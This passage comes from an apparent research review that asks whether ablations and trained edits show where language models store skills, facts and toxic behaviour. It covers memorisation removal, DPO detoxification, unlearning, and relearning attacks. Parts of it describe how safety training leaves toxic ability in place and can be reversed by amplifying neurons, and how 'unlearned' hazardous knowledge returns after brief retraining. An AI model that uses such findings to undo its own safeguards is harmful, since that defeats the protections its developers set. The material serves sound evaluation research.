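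Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a rule from examples. The transformers first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as they memorised the rules in their training data. Removing flat directions from one MLP block recovered about half of the performance on new rules that they had lost. Removing them from the attention heads in the same layer only made performance worse.

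### The abilities that survived

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited language model on reasoning, factual questions and mathematics. In open-book questions the prompt includes a text with the answer, while in closed-book questions the model has to recall it. The table gives the edited model's scores as shares of the original model's scores.

| Kind of task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
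| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The ranges cover selected tests. The range for mathematics leaves out a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, on which the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of its original value. The score for counting objects in a list, a task close to arithmetic, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

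Guessing can also make performance on multiple-choice tests look more robust than it is. Two comparisons avoid this problem because each holds the form of the answer constant. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, the model kept 83% of its score without a source text and 95% with one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%. The edit therefore appears to affect recall and calculation more than reading or reasoning.

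The reported gain in logic is less certain. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and Merullo and colleagues give the expression "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improved reasoning. The edited model correctly answers "False", but it wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true and combines the parts in the wrong order, and the two mistakes cancel out. One example doesn't show that the other gains are accidental, but the higher score may not reflect better logic.

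A word problem shows the damage more convincingly. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model repeats the original model's solution word for word up to the final sum, correctly working out 80 and 160 sheep. It then adds 20, 80 and 160 and gets 220 instead of 260, though its method is still correct. Most of the edited model's solutions differ more from the originals, so this example isolates the error unusually well.

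The edit hurt accuracy on rare kinds of facts more than on common ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering by rarity is approximate because the researchers had to estimate how common each relation was from a related model with different training data.

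### Three explanations for the lost arithmetic

The model might have memorised its sums, in which case the edit removed them along with the other memorised text. The 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 are few enough for a model of this size to store. Merullo and colleagues also found that two-digit sums activate the flattest half of the directions unusually strongly, as memorised passages do. But half of all directions is a large set, so sums and passages could use different parts of it.

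Research on how models add makes it less likely that they rely purely on memorisation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 Goodfire article co-written by Merullo, describes a set of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for several kinds of addition. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

The neurons represent a number by its remainders, each as a position on a circle. For example, 17 is at position 1 on a circle of two, 2 on a circle of five and 7 on a circle of ten. The model adds the positions on every circle in parallel. Changing these positions changed the month in the answer as expected, but only with signals many times stronger than normal. OLMo may add differently, but a model that uses the same mechanism for sums and months has not simply stored a table of sums.

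Errors on changed problems do not settle the question either. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reports that changing the numbers in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, lowered accuracy by 12 to 26 percentage points. The paper attributes much of this loss to faulty arithmetic, especially with larger numbers, and accuracy fell much less on two simpler sets of problems. The loss is therefore not clear evidence that the models had memorised the original problems.

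More plausibly, arithmetic uses narrow directions of its own. These would look flat because the model uses them for few texts, even if they carry out a precise and general calculation. Merullo and colleagues accept this possibility, and Bernstein and colleagues show how it can arise in a simple linear model. When a useful feature is weak enough relative to the amount of data, its direction mixes with those that only fit noise, so removing the flat directions removes the useful feature too.

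Arithmetic may also be so fragile that almost any damage would harm it. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, deletion of neurons and standard compression methods, and tested them on 16 tasks with short answers. Within a model, different kinds of random damage made the tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. Arithmetic failed sooner with each number added to a sum. The models also lost rare facts before common ones, as Merullo and colleagues saw after their edit.

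Other studies have also found that small disturbances can disrupt arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the first token of answers to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing some layers near the middle greatly reduced performance, even though the task required no written reasoning. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that errors in sums cluster where a little internal noise can change whether the model carries a one. The error in the sheep problem does not fit that pattern, since a missed carry would have given 160, not 220.

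The BalancedSubnet scores are evidence that fragility doesn't fully explain the loss of arithmetic. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but damaged arithmetic less. If arithmetic were simply the first ability to fail, BalancedSubnet should have damaged it at least as much. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Intact model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
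|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Quiz questions without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |

At similar perplexity, one edit does more damage to arithmetic and the other to the sports task, which is a double dissociation. The evidence is limited because the sports and adjective tasks were singled out from 27 reasoning tasks only after the results were known, and the edits differ in kind as well as in place. BalancedSubnet was also explicitly trained to preserve ordinary text, and some of its failures may come from its tendency to produce nonsense. Still, the amount of damage alone does not easily explain the arithmetic loss.

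Narrow directions therefore seem the best current explanation, and fragility probably makes the loss of arithmetic worse. The published results do not rule out that the model had memorised some of its sums.

### Experiments that could decide

To test directly whether arithmetic is just fragile, a researcher could match lesions by overall performance, the control proposed earlier for language neurons. They would delete random components from the same matrices until perplexity reached 22.84, as it did after the curvature edit, and check whether arithmetic fell as far. A quicker check would be to test arithmetic on the model Merullo and colleagues already pruned by singular value, which has similar perplexity but no reported arithmetic scores.

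A researcher could test whether a model stores each sum separately or uses a shared calculation by adding many varied sums to the 20 million tokens used to measure curvature. This should raise the curvature of any direction that all sums use, so repeating the edit with the new measurements would spare that direction. Testing the model on sums left out of that text would show whether they are protected too. If the model had stored each sum separately, the added sums would do little to protect the others.

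OLMo's training data are public, so another test of memorisation would be to count how often each sum appears in them, then compare the edit's effect on common and rare sums with the same number of digits and carries. If the edit harmed rare sums more, as it did with facts, that would suggest the model had memorised the answers, provided that random damage did not produce the same difference.

Restoring some of the components that the edit removed would show whether arithmetic and recitation depend on the same ones. The researcher would restore the deleted components that are most active on sums and, in a separate test, an equal number chosen at random. If the first group restored arithmetic but the model still could not recite the passages, the two abilities would depend on different components within the flat part of the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*,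 a summary of the original study, suggests a related idea for future work, training useful abilities back in after the edit. That could repair the model, but it might teach the model a new way to add, so recovered arithmetic would be weak evidence of where the original ability was located.

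## Stopping toxic text and removing a skill with trained edits

Researchers can try to prevent side effects, such as the curvature edit's damage to arithmetic, by training the edit. An optimiser adjusts the edit until it harms the target and spares everything else, as in BalancedSubnet. Researchers have trained edits against behaviours, such as writing toxic text, and against capabilities, such as translation. The resulting damage can be very selective, but it is weaker evidence about where the behaviour or capability is located in the model, because the edit was trained to be selective.

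### Cutting twelve connections in GPT-2

GPT-2 small often continues an abusive prompt with more abuse. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop this by cutting connections between parts of the model. They treated it as 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Nodes pass their outputs through the residual stream, so almost every node receives the output of every earlier one, which gives 11,611 connections. Cutting a connection blocks one node's output from one later node and leaves it available to the rest.

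Each connection had a weight w between 0 and 1, and the later node received

w × actual output + (1 − w) × replacement value

All the weights started at 1. Training then adjusted them to minimise

loss on ordinary text − 0.2 × loss on toxic text + penalty for cuts

The toxic text came from posts on the forum 4chan. After training, the researchers rounded each mask weight to 0 or 1. The first mask cut 12 connections, using zero as the replacement value. A second mask cut 84, using average values as replacements and putting slightly less emphasis on toxic text. The table compares both with fine-tuning, which adjusted the model's own weights towards the same goal. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's continuations from 0 to 1.

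| Model | Toxicity of continuations | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Cutting 0.1% of the connections reduced toxicity by more than a quarter and had almost no effect on ordinary text. On the prompts that had led the original model to write the most toxic continuations, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Part of that fall may be due to chance. If the model samples its continuations at random, a prompt chosen for one very toxic continuation will tend to get a milder one next time, even without an edit.

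The loss on toxic text hardly changed, although training was meant to raise it. The edited model writes less toxic text but predicts it about as well as before, so the cuts left most of the capability in place.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic continuations, but the model became very bad at predicting ordinary text that followed toxic text. It had apparently learned to produce nonsense after toxic text, and nonsense gets a low toxicity score. Li and colleagues found this only because they tested a related task that they thought such an edit was likely to damage.

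### What preference training leaves in place

Developers more often reduce toxicity with preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of continuations to make the better one more probable and the worse one less probable than in the original model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's last-layer activations to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was 94% accurate, and its weights define a toxic direction in the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They selected the 128 of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons whose vectors were most similar to the toxic direction, and found that several of the top ones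 promote swear words and insults.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and the toxic neurons' vectors were still there, but the neurons were less active. Small changes in many earlier neurons had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Most of those earlier neurons are inactive on these prompts, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. A small change to its vector therefore pushes the stream slightly in the direction opposite to that change, and thousands of these pushes add up.

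Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors without erasing them. To test this, they made seven toxic neurons in the trained model respond more strongly by multiplying their input weights by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same.

The trained model can therefore still produce toxic text. The test is weaker evidence that DPO works by making these neurons less active, because a tenfold increase may make them far more active than they were in the original model. Amplifying toxic vectors enough might make almost any version of the model produce toxic text.

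### Silencing the toxic neurons

Ablation offers a more direct test. If DPO works by dampening the toxic neurons, ablating those neurons in the original model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same model and prompts, and also set groups of neurons to their post-DPO activations. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's scores.

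| Change to the original model | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | – |
| 128 toxic neurons set to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| 128 toxic neurons set to their values after DPO | 0.404 | 20% |
| All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity, set to their values after DPO | 0.114 | 138% |
| DPO itself | 0.208 | 100% |

Silencing the toxic neurons reproduced less than a fifth of the effect. This figure could understate their contribution, because later parts of the network may have compensated for the loss. However, Yang and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's output moved along the toxic direction, and the quietened toxic neurons accounted for only 4.9% of the total reduction.

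The rest came from small changes in 58% of all the model's neurons. Those that push towards toxicity became less active, and those that push away from it became more active, or less negative. Setting all of these neurons to their values after DPO reduced toxicity further than DPO did, probably because this left out the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity. It also made the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences less like the real ones, and the overlap score fell from 0.193 to 0.171.

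A later version of the study found similarly widespread changes in three larger models. Yang and colleagues suggest that DPO only thinly masks toxicity, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring it back. Their results support Lee and colleagues' claim that the capability survives, but not their claim that a few neurons explain why the behaviour stopped. Amplifying those neurons can produce toxic text, but quietening them is a small part of what training does.

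### Adding a suppressor

An edit can also reduce toxicity without switching off anything that produces it. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a similar toxicity probe on Llama-2 7B and chose 16,384 neurons, about 5% of the total, whose input weights pointed away from the toxic direction. Toxic text normally leaves these neurons inactive. They added the toxic direction to the neurons' input weights, so that toxic text activates them and their output steers the model away from toxicity.

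The table gives the results on two toxicity tests (lower is better) and the average of four tests of general ability (higher is better). It includes three variants of the edit.

| Edit | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Toxic direction added to the chosen neurons | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Toxic direction added to random neurons | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 |
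| Random direction added to the chosen neurons | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 |
| Toxic direction subtracted from the neurons most aligned with it | 34.8 | 79.9 | 35.1 |

Llama-2 scored only 14.6% on school mathematics before the edit, so it had little mathematical ability to lose. Mistral 7B, which started at 42.8%, is a better check. The edit lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.9 to 7.7 but its mathematics score only to 42.5%.

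On RealToxicityPrompts, editing random neurons achieved almost 80% of the full reduction in toxicity, so the direction of the edit mattered more than the choice of neurons. That conclusion does not hold for ToxiGen, which covers subtler hate speech. Editing random neurons there achieved only about 12% of the full reduction, so the choice of neurons mattered a great deal.

The last variant, which weakens the neurons that respond most to toxic text, is the closest to an ablation, and it worked much less well than adding a suppressor. Wang and colleagues used the method to make Llama-2's chat model refuse 77.4% of prompts designed to get round its safety training, up from 64.6%. Reversing the sign of the edit lowered the refusal rate to 49.5%. The edit behaves like an added control and gives little information about which parts of the original model produce the behaviour.

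### Training a model to lose a skill

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove skills from Llama-3.2-1B. They left the original weights unchanged and added a trained term to the attention and MLP matrices:

edited matrix = original matrix + 8 × B × A

B has two columns and A has two rows, so the added term can detect only two patterns in its input and write only two patterns to its output. This is called a low-rank edit. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, it requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

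Every training question has a right and a wrong answer, such as "bonjour" and "adios" for a question asking for the French for "hello". Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

| Term | Quantity to minimise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Log-probability of the right answer − log-probability of the wrong one | Make the model unable to choose between them |
| General text | Average squared size of the edit's output on ordinary text | Preserve language modelling |
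| Norm | Average square of the numbers in A and B | Keep the edit small |
| Sparsity | Average absolute value of the numbers in A and B | Concentrate the edit in few places |

For grammar tasks, the target term compares a correct and an incorrect sentence by their average log-probability per token.

The researchers want the two answers to become equally probable, but the target term as written has no minimum there. It keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, so the other terms or the end of training must stop the decrease. This matters because a model that reliably prefers wrong answers can still tell them from right ones.

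Fu and colleagues built 24 tasks, including translation, logic and emotional understanding. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 200 to 400 examples for each task, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They tested removing five skills, including the name task, and edited only ten components each time.

| Skill removed | Accuracy lost on that skill | Average score on 24 tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
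| None | – | 0.50 | 11.1 |
| Translation | 20 points | 0.49 | 11.2 |
| Common sense | 21 points | 0.47 | 11.2 |
| Name task | 43 points | 0.49 | 11.2 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 points | 0.50 | 11.1 |
| Analogies | 20 points | 0.48 | 11.1 |

For comparison, the researchers used eight existing methods to find ten important components per skill and then added noise to them. On the name task, this raised perplexity to between 20 and 210 and cut the average score to 0.25 or less. The trained edit did far less general damage. But it was the only method trained to limit such damage, so the comparison does not show that it found a better location.

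The losses on the target skills are less certain than they appear in the table. The test sets contained a tenth of each task's examples, or 20 to 40 questions, so a drop of 20 points is a difference of four to eight answers. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so a 20-point drop would be a complete loss for a model that started at 70% but a partial one for a model that started at 95%.

The average over 24 tasks could also hide severe damage to a closely related task. When the researchers removed analogies, the average fell by 0.02, which would be a 48-point loss if it all came from one task. The model also had to write the answer on the 24 tasks, whereas on the target skill it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, which is the ability that training targeted. Using both measures on every task would show whether the contrast depends on how the model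 is tested.

### From the edit to the location of a skill

Fu and colleagues infer from these results that a skill occupies a small subspace of the model's weights, spread over many layers. Part of their evidence is that edits of rank 4 and 8 usually removed less than edits of rank 2. But a rank-8 edit can do everything a rank-2 edit can, by leaving its extra patterns at zero, so the weaker results must come from training. One possible cause is the multiplier in front of B × A, which is 16 divided by the rank. If the researchers used 16 at every rank, the multiplier fell from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8.

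A small edit can also disable something large, as a blown fuse stops an oven. The success of a rank-2 edit shows that two patterns per matrix are enough to disrupt the skill, but the skill itself may need many more. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace they find may not be the only one or the smallest.

They also measure where a skill lies by the size of the trained edit in each layer. Edits for basic language skills are largest in early to middle layers, those for complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and those for creative tasks later still. Across 67 grammar tasks, edits for word forms peak earliest and those for sentence structure peak later. Edits for related tasks also resemble one another.

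The pattern is plausible, but the largest edit may mark the place where interference is easiest. Training favours changes that disrupt the answers with little effect on ordinary text, and the best place for such changes could be several layers after the model has computed the answer. A researcher could test the inference by ablating the layers with the largest edits, without any training, and checking whether the related skill declines most.

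### Selective damage as a training goal

In a standard ablation test, the researcher locates the part by some other method before removing it. The test could therefore fail, so selective damage is evidence that the part was located correctly. When an edit is optimised to cause selective damage, finding that damage afterwards mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

Two different edits can produce the same result. In a made-up example, the model gives "bonjour" a logit of 5 and "adios" a logit of 2. One edit disables the part that retrieves French words, which lowers the logit for "bonjour" to 2. Another doesn't affect retrieval but adds 3 to the logit for "adios" whenever the prompt asks for a translation. Both edits produce a tie and leave other tasks unchanged, but the second only changes the output after the model has translated the word.

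Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of location. They studied the tendency of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, to repeat common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed "truthful" vector at those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than adding it at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which by the usual standard is strong evidence of location.

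Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits. Trained edits at the 16 located heads did about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. Edits at random heads often did just as well, including at the ones that had failed before. Wang and Veitch next trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as the full training. None of those five heads had scored highly with the probes.

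The original contrast came from a weak edit that happened to suit the heads chosen using the same data. If an edit is strong enough to succeed almost anywhere, we can't learn anything about a location from the edit's success there.

*CausalDetox* (2026) selects attention heads by estimating how likely they are to be both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, and concludes that these heads are a minimal set responsible for toxic text. Reducing toxicity by intervening at those heads is useful, but showing that they are responsible also requires showing that equally well-trained edits elsewhere do worse.

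### Holding out the neighbouring tasks

One safeguard is to test the edit on neighbouring tasks not used to train it. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) show how much selectivity can depend on the training examples. They trained masks that delete individual weights from GPT-2 models to suppress small sets of related facts, such as "A house is a building." They rewarded a mask for making the answers unpredictable, for leaving predictions on other facts and ordinary text unchanged, and for deleting few weights.

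For sets of 11 to 19 facts in GPT-2 small, the masks deleted 1.4% of the weights in the upper half of the model. The table gives the average change in perplexity on test data.

| | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before deletion | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Change with trained mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Change with random mask | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |

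When the researchers stopped rewarding the preservation of other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700, so the selectivity came largely from that reward.

The other facts in the test were new examples, but they were not close neighbours of the targets, because Bayazit and colleagues had excluded every fact that shared a subject or an answer with a target. A stricter test would include such facts without training on any of them.

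On 20 paraphrases, the masks raised the perplexity of three sets of target facts by 492 to 916, similar to the increase on the trained wording. But the intact model's average perplexity on the paraphrases was already 3,231, so the increase was only about a fifth, whereas perplexity on the trained wording more than quadrupled. Much of the suppression therefore seems to have been specific to the trained wording.

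The 24 tasks in *SCALPEL* are partly held out. Fu and colleagues trained the edit on general text rather than on these tasks, but they chose its settings to maximise the product of the target loss and the average task score on development data. Reserving a few tasks closely related to the removed skill for the final test would avoid this. For translation, these might include giving English synonyms and identifying a word's language.

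Success on held-out neighbours is good evidence that the damage is selective, but it does not identify the mechanism, because a well-designed suppressor would pass the same test.

### Allowing only deletions

An edit that only deletes cannot add the kind of suppressor that *Model Surgery* adds, because a mask cannot put a new vector into the model. Li and colleagues argue that cutting connections can only reduce the information available to later computations. The edit therefore has to rely on specialisation the model already has.

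Deletion can still suppress a behaviour indirectly. If the deleted part normally inhibits another part that suppresses the behaviour, deleting it activates the suppressor and leaves the mechanism that produces the behaviour intact.

There are also so many possible deletions that training a mask may find a selective one even if no separate mechanism exists. For example, there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 12 of GPT-2's 11,611 connections. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks that deleted far more, roughly 600,000 weights, to suppress fewer than twenty facts.

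Repeating the training gives some indication of whether this has happened. When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts from different random starting points, the masks shared only 3–4% of their weights. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.6%, so the choice of weights was not arbitrary, but it was far from unique. Deleting one mask's weights raised the perplexity of the target facts by 379 on average, while deleting only the weights common to three masks raised it by 8. Each mask apparently disrupts the facts in a different way, and none can be identified as the place where the model stores them.

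### Training edits for arbitrary targets

A third check measures how much an optimiser can achieve when there is no mechanism to find. *CausalGym* (2024) uses this check to compare ways of intervening on a model's grammar. One of these methods trains the intervention to change the model's next word. Earlier researchers had found that a variant of it could produce large effects even in an untrained network with random weights.

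To correct for this, *CausalGym* includes control tasks. The sentences stay the same, but the two grammatical continuations become the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". The score is then

selectivity = effect on the real task − effect on the control task

A trained removal needs a similar control. For *SCALPEL*, a researcher could draw a few hundred questions at random from all 24 tasks, treat them as a skill, and train the same kind of edit against them. If accuracy on those questions fell by 20 points while the average score on the rest stayed near 0.50, a similar result for translation would be weak evidence of how the model translates. The researcher could also train the translation edit in ten randomly chosen components, as Wang and Veitch did with attention heads.

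Testing each edit on questions that were not used to train it makes the comparison more informative. An edit that disrupts a real translation mechanism should also harm new translations. An edit trained against a random collection of questions has no common mechanism to disrupt, so it should do little harm to new questions drawn in the same way. If the translation edit does more harm to new questions than the random one, that would be evidence that the translation questions depend on something shared, although it could still be a shared answer format.

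Bayazit and colleagues ran a similar test. They randomly split a set of common-sense facts in half and trained a mask on one half. After brief retraining for a quiz, the masked model did worse on questions about that half than on questions about the other. They take this as evidence that the mask removes specific knowledge, which may be true if GPT-2 stores each fact separately. But a random half of a list has no mechanism of its own, so we would also expect this result if the method could suppress almost any short list of facts.

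## Testing by retraining whether removed knowledge is gone

A model that fails a question after an edit may have lost the answer, or the answer may still be stored in its weights but not appear in its output. Brief retraining can help distinguish the two, as in the earlier example of addition, but the result should be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

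Training such a comparison model from scratch is usually impractical for facts from a large model's original training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the need for one by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on the others.

They studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge. By their definition, a fact is gone if the final weights would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from the randomness of training. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights would differ predictably had the year been 1949, they still contain the answer.

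The test has four steps.

1. The researchers choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into a set T and a set V.
2. They unlearn both sets.
3. They retrain the model on T alone.
4. They test it on V.

Retraining on T cannot teach the facts in V, so if accuracy on V returns, the weights must have held those facts all along. Deeb and Roger measure this by

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

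The experiments used Llama 3 8B and several sets of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. One unlearning method raised the loss on the target facts while keeping it low on other text. Another, RMU, disturbed the model's activations on the target material and preserved them elsewhere. The third trained the model on wrong answers.

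For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before removal. This was true of every removal method, at settings that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In one test, which used facts from exams in many subjects, retraining the model on four groups of subjects also restored its knowledge of a fifth group.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. In a hypothetical test with four options per question, if the unlearned model scores 70% and the original scores 80%, the recovery rate is 88%, but it falls to 82% if we count only accuracy above chance. Correcting for guessing does not change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

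The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments with freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for older knowledge.

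The researchers also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The weights that held the birthdays could not change, yet accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

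A failure to recover V is weaker evidence, because retraining on T might not uncover V if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming, where practice on some programs helps with others.

Later studies still use retraining but have found new ways its results can be misread. Suppose retraining raises one model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and another's from 45% to 65%. The second model gained less but ended up with more of the target knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares unlearning methods at points where each has lowered accuracy on the target by the same amount.

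A model can also resist retraining because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics when retrained after RMU, and warns that some apparent resistance in other models was a general collapse. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that retraining on harmless text that doesn't concern the removed topic can also bring forgotten content back, mainly because of shared syntax.

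### Does it matter which weights change?

If unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in place, one remedy is to find the weights that store it and change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They used 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of the pairs.

They first compared three existing methods for choosing weights against random selection, changing the output vectors of 10% of the MLP neurons in each case. Their main score combines forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better. In Llama-3.1-8B, random selection scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo-2 7B, random selection scored 0.582 and the methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

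The methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues set up a test where they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the facts to be kept, then taught it the facts to be forgotten by changing only the output vectors of a random 10% of neurons. They then made the model unlearn those facts by changing either the same vectors or those of a different random 10% of neurons. The table gives the average scores over five repetitions for four training objectives.

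| Objective | Llama: storing vectors | Llama: other vectors | OLMo: storing vectors | OLMo: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No difference was significant or exceeded 0.007. Lee and colleagues then trained the vectors more directly, to make every MLP block's output match that of the model that had never seen the forgotten facts. The other vectors did about as well as the storing ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

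The conclusion holds for what Lee and colleagues measured, which is the model's output and how easily a prompt draws out the forgotten text. But when they changed only the other vectors, the storing vectors did not change, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Suppressing a fact by changing other weights can therefore score as well as changing the weights that store it. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the models to see which kind of forgetting lasts.

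### Editing the stage where a model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested how long the change lasts and found that it depends on where the model is edited. Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into two stages. In the first, called lookup, the model reads an athlete's name and MLP blocks add information about the athlete, including the sport. In the second, later parts of the model extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

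Methods such as causal tracing rank parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the extraction stage. Editing those parts would then leave the looked-up fact in the residual stream, where the model could still use it to answer another kind of question. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

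They then fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Each method could change the same number of weights. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than those edited by the other methods, by more than 40 percentage points.

They also applied Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes and asking it about the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after edits at the lookup stage, compared with up to 63% after edits placed by causal tracing. Probes on the early layers still recovered the true sport almost perfectly after edits placed by tracing, but much less well after lookup edits.

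The retraining result comes from only one of their tasks. After they edited the model to change every basketball player's sport, retraining it on half the players taught it to answer "basketball" for the rest, so recovering those answers was not evidence that the original knowledge had remained. On CounterFact, the set of general facts described earlier, none of the edited models relearned much, so the test could not distinguish between the editing methods. Lookup edits caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts there, but the evidence that they last longer comes mainly from facts about athletes in three sports.

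The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues compared how well the model forgot with two scattered random sets of neurons, whereas Guo and colleagues compared two stages of a computation to see whether the forgetting survived new questions and retraining. Many places in a network may work for changing an answer, but fewer may work if the change has to last.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test because it retrains models in which the location of the knowledge is known. The researchers wrote personal details of invented people into chosen weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then ran three existing unlearning methods and an "oracle" that could change only the weights holding the details to be forgotten.

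The researchers scored each method's precision as the probability that a weight that stored the information showed more sign of being targeted than a weight from elsewhere, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 and the oracle scored 0.915, although SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle did. The researchers then retrained the models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten addresses again. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO's model was just as resistant.

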